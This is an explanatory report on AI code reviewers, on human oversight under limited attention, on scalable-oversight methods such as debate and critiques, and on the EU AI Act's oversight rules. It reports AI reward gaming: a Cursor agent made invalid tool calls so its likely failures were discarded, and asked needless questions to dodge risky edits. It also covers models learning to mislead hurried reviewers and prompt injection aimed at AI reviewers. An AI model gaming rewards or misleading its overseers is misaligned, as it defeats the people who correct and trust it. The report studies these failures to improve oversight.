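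The speed measure, days per thousand lines, makes large changes look faster. A 100-line change decided in one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change decided in three days counts as three. In the projects that became faster, agents tended to review larger changes, which may explain some of the gain. But reviews that agents started were less likely to take more than two days. That measure does not adjust for size, so part of the gain is probably real. These results are all associations, because projects chose which changes to give to AI reviewers.

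### The case for ending human review

In the June essay *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human inspection for most changes. He relies on earlier research and presents no new experiment.

He claims that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. He says people rarely find deep logical faults, while agents can check each change against the whole codebase without tiring and can explain it better than a busy colleague. He cites SWE-bench, where agents went from solving under 2% of problems to over 70% in about two years. But solving a problem is different from spotting errors in someone else's solution. In the test by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches even at high effort. Human reviewers might do no better, since neither that test nor the one by Pereira and colleagues gave people the same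 material. Agents' explanations also share knowledge only if people read them.

Monperrus also claims that having people review AI-written code is a dead end, because reviewers approve plausible code without properly checking it and the queue still delays delivery. Records from companies with coding agents support much of this, since people came to review a smaller share of changes or took longer to review them. However, weak human review does not prove that AI reviewers would provide the assurance it lacks, and a team could also respond by submitting fewer changes.

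Finally, he claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and every improvement in AI review leaves fewer faults for people to find. The point about diminishing returns is sound, but he doesn't estimate how many faults remain or what they cost. He also describes AI reviews as "deterministic", meaning they give the same result every time. But in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had one model review the same material in separate sessions, and two sessions shared only about 52% of their findings.

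Monperrus argues against having people read every change, but he would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. So that AI reviewers miss fewer faults, he would require several independent agents to agree. He would settle questions of architecture in design documents, because reviewers of individual changes rarely address them. He concedes that there is no complete defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI reviewer inside the submitted code.

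### Errors that the writer and reviewer share

Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that models from the same family share their design and training data, so a reviewing model may share the misconception that caused the error in the code.

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and an AI reviewer normally catches 70% of faults. Then faulty changes that pass review make up 3% of all changes. If the reviewer shares the agent's misconception behind half of the faults and misses all of those, it catches only 35% of faults, and the share rises to 6.5%.

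OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Authors changed their code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. In a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known faults in Codex's code than in human code. When it had less computing time, the share it found fell faster for Codex's code.

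These differences are consistent with shared blind spots, but Codex's faults may also have been harder to find. The test also excluded the most worrying cases, the faults that an earlier AI reviewer had overlooked, because it used only faults which that reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. Trębacz also warned that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer does not flag.

Song tested whether reviews by two different models catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 64 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

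The second company's model may have been better at the task. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews together, and the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 between them. Some errors may have been hard for any model, or the two models may have shared weaknesses. Song worked alone, the study has not been peer reviewed, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand, so the study offers only tentative support for mixing models.

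*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely reveal which model is behind a product, so they cannot settle the question. The paper proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers from the same and different model families.

### What the change was for

According to Trębacz, an AI reviewer will not have access to all of the developer's intentions, so it often has to guess what a change is meant to achieve. The developer at the online shop asked for the page to stop rejecting valid Northern Irish postcodes. She did not write that it must still reject invalid ones, which a colleague who had dealt with undeliverable parcels would have known.

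AI reviewers can also be too strict about requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judged correct code as not meeting the task's requirements. These false alarms take a lot of effort to check because the developer has to reconsider what she wanted as well as how the code works.

Even a written request can leave the purpose of a change unclear. Shen and colleagues gave the models the full text of each reported problem, but for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, that text may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Unclear requests, rather than poor reviewing, may therefore explain part of the 45% acceptance rate. A colleague could have asked the requester what they wanted.

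A detailed specification would give an AI reviewer something to check the code against. Somebody still has to write it and notice what it leaves out, which moves some of the human work to an earlier stage. An AI reviewer can find some faults without a specification. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with and without the original request, probably because many of the planted errors were visible in the material itself.

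### Who answers for an approval?

Monperrus acknowledges that automated approval leaves an accountability gap when a change causes harm. He proposes sending uncertain and high-risk changes to a person. If an AI system decides which changes those are, no person will review a dangerous change that it classifies as routine. An attacker using hidden instructions would try to get a harmful change classified that way.

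A named person can be responsible for code even if nobody else reviews it. In Crawshaw's team, whoever instructs the agent answers for its code. This arrangement may be common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in the public GitHub projects it examined, the developer who started the agent was the only person to check 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

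The same analysis found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. People were checking a larger share of the agents' work, at least in these projects. Agent work received more independent review than human work if the researchers counted the developer who started the agent as a reviewer, and less if they counted that developer as the author.

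### A theory built from practitioners' arguments

Such results can reverse depending on the counting method, so Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain their causes. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and used an AI system to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then built a causal model from these labels, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

Most paths in the model run through reviewer skill and review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. When reviewers read less closely because there is more code, they learn less about it, which makes the next change harder to review. A team could therefore lose review capacity over time even with the same number of reviewers.

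In the theory, an AI reviewer that handles routine checks makes human reviewers more effective. Using it to replace them shortens waits, but people then miss the reading that teaches them the code and makes them feel responsible for it. Even an attentive reviewer who concentrates on design and leaves the individual lines to AI may gradually stop understanding how the program works. Agarwal and colleagues call this loss "comprehension debt".

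Practitioners disagreed about whether full automation improves code quality. One source claimed that a commercial AI reviewer caught about 82% of planted bugs, while another said that automated review finds style problems but misses serious ones. Practitioners also disagreed about whether approval rules cause delay. According to the theory, these rules shorten waits when they require human approval only for important changes and lengthen waits when they require it for every change.

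Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed and not validated. It is based on online arguments, including some from companies that sell AI reviewers, and some of the texts may be AI-written. The theory does make testable predictions. For example, it implies that a team that stops reading its code will later take longer to repair it, even if the fault rate has not risen.

### Which tasks can a team delegate?

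The evidence supports delegating some review tasks much better than others:

| Task | Evidence for delegation |
|---|---|
| Searching for faults before a person decides | Good, if the tool raises few false alarms |
| Checking style and conventions | Good, and older automatic tools already do much of it |
| Summarising a change | Mixed, because decisions are faster but people may inspect less |
| Approving a change that no person has read | Weak, because many plausible but wrong changes get through |
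| Judging whether a change serves its purpose | Weak, unless someone has written down the purpose in detail |
| Spreading knowledge within the team | Weak, because an explanation does not ensure that anyone learns the code |
| Answering for harm | None, because a person or organisation has to do this |

There is no direct comparison of human and AI reviewers at approving code changes. Researchers could give the same changes, with known faults, to people alone, AI reviewers alone, and people assisted by AI, then record which faults each group caught and how many minutes people spent. If AI reviewers alone caught as many serious faults as people given a realistic amount of time to review, the case for automatic approval would be much stronger.

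A team can reasonably let an AI reviewer approve a spelling correction on a help page, because a wrong approval there would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The team doesn't need evidence that AI reviewers are more accurate with small changes to justify this decision.

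## Designing oversight around limited human attention

Wrongly approving a payment change can cost a company far more than wrongly approving a spelling correction. When reviewers can't check every change with equal care, how they divide their time can matter as much as how much time they have.

### Dividing 300 minutes among 40 changes

Suppose the online shop's reviewers have 300 minutes to review 40 changes. Four changes affect payments, and each has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100 units of money. The other 36 affect help pages and internal reports, and each has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 2 units. Without review, the expected loss is 80 from the payment changes (4 × 0.2 × 100) and 3.6 from the others (36 × 0.05 × 2), or about 84 in total.

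Let the chance that a reviewer finds a fault in t minutes be

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/15)

This gives 63% after 15 minutes, 86% after 30 and 95% after 45. The curve is invented, but it is plausible that reviewers find more in the early minutes than in the later ones.

| Use of the 300 minutes | Minutes per payment change | Minutes per other change | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
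| Equal time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 33 |
| Priority to payment changes | 45 | 3.3 | 77 |
| One payment change labelled safe | 45 for three, 4.5 for one | 4.5 | 63 |
| All four labelled safe, and four harmless changes labelled risky | 3.3 | 45 for four, 3.3 for the rest | 17 |

When reviewers prioritize the payment changes, they prevent more than twice as much loss without spending more time in total. They catch fewer faults in the other 36 changes, but this adds less than one unit of loss.

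The benefit depends on correct risk labels. If someone mislabels one payment change as low-risk, the chance of detecting a problem in it falls from 95% to 26%, and the team prevents almost 14 fewer units. Spending the saved time on the other low-risk changes prevents only about 0.2 units more. With random labels, the team would prevent about 23 units on average, less than if it gave every change equal time.

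Checking the labels is therefore a good use of time. If the reviewers spent one minute checking each change's label, they would have 260 minutes left for review and could still prevent about 76.5 units. The check lowers the amount prevented by about 0.2 units when every label is right and raises it by more than 13 when it corrects the mistake in the third row, so it is worth doing if the chance of such a correction is above about 2%.

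### Who decides which changes are risky?

People often disagree about risk. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also simulates a reviewer who tires with every request, so sending her routine actions makes her more likely to miss a dangerous one. It did not observe this effect in people at work.

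A formula can make labels more consistent. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method that aerospace and car engineers use to rank possible failures. The adapted version multiplies severity, probability and exposure, and sends only failures at the two highest severity levels to a person. A person or program still has to estimate the three numbers.

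*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend not only on risk but also on how much effort a review takes and whether it can change the outcome. For example, if nobody on the team understands a risky change, a 45-minute review by the team may be less useful than a call to an outside expert. In the paper's benchmark, when people could review 20% of the output, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone let through nearly the same number of wrong answers. The paper's ranking did better on another measure, but only under the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on.

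Simple rules about what a change touches are easier to apply. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests such a rule for the lessons agents draw from past incidents. People would review only lessons that are contested, cross a boundary of authority or carry serious risk. A team could require human review for every change to the payment folder, however harmless it looks. This rule would miss the postcode fix, which is outside that folder but affects delivery labels.

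Rereading a random sample of changes labelled safe would help a team estimate how often the labels are wrong, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the team rereads 30 changes and finds no wrong labels, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

### Reviewing plans before code

A reviewer can save time by catching a mistake before an agent builds on it. If the postcode agent had first submitted a plan to accept any seven characters, the developer could have corrected it with one sentence.

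*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixed checkpoints for actions developers name in advance, and extra reviews when an agent behaves unusually or its costs build up. It also warns that frequent or rushed approval requests make reviews worse, so a checkpoint on every plan could weaken oversight.

Claude Code users often reject an agent's plan, so plan review changes what agents do, but these rejections don't show whether the review improves the resulting software.

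An agent may also depart from a good plan. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes such a case in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic check. A reviewer who had approved the expected plan and then checked only the result would have missed the error. The scientists found it by looking at the intermediate steps.

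### Small changes with tests or proofs attached

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making an agent's claims about correctness easy to challenge. Smaller changes help because a reviewer has less code to understand first. Singh and colleagues found a link between complex code and wrong approvals, which indirectly supports keeping changes small, but their experiment didn't test splitting them. Splitting may also hide a fault that arises only from two small changes together.

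A formal proof can reduce the reading further. The agent writes a precise statement of what the code does and a proof that the statement is true, and a program checks every step of the proof. The reviewer then only has to read the statement. For the postcode fix, the statement might be "the function accepts every valid postcode format and rejects everything else". If the agent left out the last four words, it could prove the statement for the loosened rule too, so the reviewer still has to notice what is missing.

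Proofs suit functions whose correct behaviour can be defined exactly, but they are little use for deciding whether a checkout page is pleasant to use. Tests apply more widely but cover only the cases somebody chose.

### Caps on agents' unfinished work

A team can limit how many unreviewed changes its agents may have open. When the agents reach the limit, they stop until someone deals with one of the changes. The five reviewers from the queueing example can check 20 changes a day, while their agents produce 32. With a limit of 20 open changes, Little's law gives an average wait of one day. The agents would be idle part of the time, but the team would lose only work that nobody had time to review.

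*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar control, which sets a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

The effect of a cap on changes awaiting review is easy to calculate for waiting time, but the cap could improve or worsen the quality of review. It removes the pressure of a growing backlog, yet when it leaves an agent idle, the quickest way to restart the agent is to approve its last change without reading it. Developers could also avoid the cap by putting more code into each change. A cap therefore works best with a limit on the size of each change and some measure of how carefully people review.

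### Planting faults to measure attention

Airports measure the attention of their baggage screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software tells screeners afterwards whether they missed one. A software team can measure its reviewers' attention the same way, by putting known faults into some changes before review and removing them before merging the code.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real faults reviewers miss, a method software engineers have called error seeding since the 1970s. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults in a month, along with nine real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers caught about 60% of the real faults too, so there were about 15 real faults and the reviewers missed about six.

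Twenty planted faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since the true rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 78%. They are certainly too few to rank individual reviewers. A team that can review 20 changes a day would have a useful overall figure after several months if it planted one fault a day, which would use about 5% of its capacity.

Planting faults may also improve detection, because it makes faults less rare and gives reviewers prompt feedback. This worked in the baggage-screening experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, though it also increased false alarms. But code reviewers might learn to recognise the planted faults and still miss real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses as well as planting artificial errors, which should make the faults more realistic.

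Of the designs considered here, seeded faults have the best evidence as a way to measure reviewers' attention. Anthropic's planted command, for instance, exposed lapses that an acceptance rate would have hidden. There is much weaker evidence that seeded faults keep code reviewers attentive over months.

### Jobs that mix review with building

A company can also divide people's days between reviewing changes and building software. Reviewers who still write code keep the skills they need to judge it, along with some of the satisfaction they would lose by only supervising. They also spend fewer hours in a row looking for rare faults.

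Mixing review with other work reduces review capacity compared with a full day of reviewing. At half an hour per change, five people could check 60 changes a day if they each reviewed for six hours, but only 20 if they each reviewed for two. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, and that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty changes when they review for two hours a day but only 50% when they review for six. The longer schedule would then triple the number of changes checked, but the number of faulty changes missed would rise more than sevenfold, from 0.4 to 3 a day.

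The 50% figure is a guess, and the evidence for this design is the most indirect of all, since it comes from studies of vigilance, job satisfaction and lost skills in other kinds of work. A company could test the design by planting the same faults in code reviewed by a team with mixed jobs and by a team of full-time reviewers, then comparing how many each team finds.

### What recursive reward modelling asks of people

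These designs assume that a reviewer with enough time can tell good work from bad. Research on scalable oversight also deals with work that people can't judge without help, and the human judge's task differs across its main methods.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, introduces recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a person gives feedback on what an agent has done, for instance by choosing the better of two attempts. A program called a reward model learns to predict these judgments, and its predictions become the reward that the agent trains on. In the recursive version, agents trained this way on narrow tasks help people judge an agent working on a broader task. For example, a person judging an AI-written novel would see a plot summary, a grammar report and notes on character development, each from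 a helper agent.

The reward model greatly reduces the number of human judgments needed, because a person doesn't have to rate everything the agent does. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Harder tasks may need many more, and Leike and colleagues list the amount of feedback as an open problem. Training the helpers also requires human judgments.

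The method also assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, as when a person can check a route through every city much faster than she could find one. As the chain of helpers grows, people do a smaller share of the judging and each of their decisions has more influence. If a tired person approves poor plot summaries, the helper will learn to write poor summaries, and everyone who later uses it to judge a novel will rely on them. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such errors grow or shrink along the chain.

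### AI-written critiques

With critiques, the person sees the work together with a list of possible faults and must judge whether each one is real.

People need help finding errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, even with unlimited time. In the Saunders study, people given AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws.

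In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested an AI critic that looked for bugs in code, an early form of the AI reviewers that companies now use. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. People therefore helped mainly by filtering out false alarms, so a hurried reviewer who accepts every critique would add almost nothing.

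### Debate with human judges

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge reads the arguments and doesn't have to examine the whole work. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Each AI debater made three arguments of at most 100 words, to hold the judges' attention. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

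Judges who read a debate on the question were right 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Those who questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for one assigned answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it finished only 8.8 points ahead.

Combining several judges' answers, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss their answers did not improve accuracy. Voting multiplies the human time needed, because every judge has to read the debate. Calling in more judges only when the first is unsure might take less time. In the pooled debate results, judges were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

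Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results, so the method still depends on people. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games. Debate worked best, but all four succeeded less often as the system being judged became stronger.

An earlier experiment suggests that people can be less accurate than the AI system they are checking. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions and could question an AI model that was right 75% of the time. They spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer. Participants who also saw arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was an early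 version of GPT-3.5, so the result is useful mainly as evidence of how people defer to an AI system.

### If the judges are hurried

Neither experiment compared rested judges with tired ones. Recchia and colleagues also excluded people who averaged less than two minutes per question, so their results describe fairly attentive judges.

Collecting more judgments is an inefficient way to make up for haste. The majority of five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time will be right about 94% of the time. If haste lowers each judge's accuracy to 65%, matching that result takes 25 judges. Hurrying them then saves total review time only if they work more than five times as fast.

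Extra judges, like extra AI reviewers, help only if they make different mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators' errors can be correlated. If hurried reviewers all trust tidy code with a confidently worded summary, 25 of them will approve the same bad change.

### When approvals become training data

Such shared mistakes become more serious when a company trains its agents on people's approvals, because the agents learn from approved changes whether or not anyone read them.

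Suppose an agent can fix the postcode fault either with a sound 60-line change that checks the official formats or with a single line that accepts any seven characters.

| | Approved after careful reading | Approved after a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Sound 60-line fix | 90% | 70% |
| Loose one-line fix | 20% | 85% |

Training reinforces the fix that gets more approvals. Careful reviewers approve the sound fix more often, but hurried reviewers favour the loose one, so an agent trained on their approvals learns to write code that merely looks correct, even if it has no intention to deceive. In this invented example, training starts to favour the loose fix once more than about 82% of reviews are hurried.

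Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from human feedback. People judged from flat images whether the hand was reaching for an object, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead. Casper and colleagues also note that paying evaluators per example rewards them for cutting corners.

Some coding tools already learn from their users' choices. Cursor, a code editor, has trained its suggestion feature on what people accept and reject, and the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. A similar demonstration, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses the Tab key and as rejected if they don't within ten seconds. The signal is the same whether the user read the suggestion before pressing Tab or pressed it by reflex.

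Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. The agent found two ways to exploit the reward, both of which Cursor detected and corrected. It deliberately made invalid requests to its tools on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples. It also asked unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

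Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt to fool them becomes a bug report. This works for failures that users notice, but an edit that stays in the code counts in the agent's favour even if it stayed because nobody read it.

The best-known experiment on this risk is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers and programs. After training meant to imitate human approval, the model was barely more accurate, but people approved its programs about 14 percentage points more often. People's error rate in judging programs rose from 31% to 46%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit.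 They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim.

The incentive is real, but nobody has reliably measured how much hurried approvals change what coding agents write. A company can reduce the risk by leaving silent approvals out of the training data, or by giving more weight to later evidence, such as whether a change caused an incident.

### "The Oversight Fallacy" and a reply

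Passi and Singh argue that companies and policymakers rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the means to do so. An effective overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. In the products they studied, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglected the knowledge and observation that users need to decide when to use them.

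In one cited test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking that one answer by reading every message at 240 words a minute would take a person half an hour, a tenth of the review time in the allocation example.

Passi and Singh want builders to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it, and to show only the information a user needs. They want organisations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the work. Without these, the overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures that others caused. Their biology laboratory cases come from a team that was testing agents, so they illustrate how oversight fails but not how often.

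A critic could accept this diagnosis but reject the remedy, because training, tracing and auditing all take human attention, which is already scarce. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more planted commands than people did. On this view, companies should spend less on equipping overseers and more on automatic checks and fixed limits, which work equally well when reviewers are tired.

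The reply is convincing for actions that are clearly dangerous, such as deleting a database, but much weaker for deciding whether work is right. The agent that used one fly to represent the group broke no rule that a sandbox could enforce, and its work passed the automatic check. Better observation can also take little time. In another task, the laboratory's lead researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by glancing at a graph, because the traces of the left and right legs should rise and fall in turn. Fixed limits and better tools for overseers therefore address different failures, and a company that can automate the limits has more attention left for checking whether work is right.

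### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of failure
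- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

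The Act treats two main groups of systems as high-risk. One covers listed uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts, with exceptions for some minor tasks. The other covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices and machines. An agent that fixes an online shop's postcode rule would normally fall into neither group. Article 14 would apply to a system that screens job applicants, even if coding agents wrote it.

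These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Article 14 covers all four of Passi and Singh's conditions, but it sets no maximum workload or minimum time per decision. An employer could give an overseer training, authority and a stop button, but send her 500 cases a day. Regulators might decide that such oversight isn't effective, but they would have no numerical limit to enforce. The requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias may achieve little, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent that bias.

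The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A company that used an AI system to score its reviewers on planted faults might therefore have to arrange human oversight of that system too.
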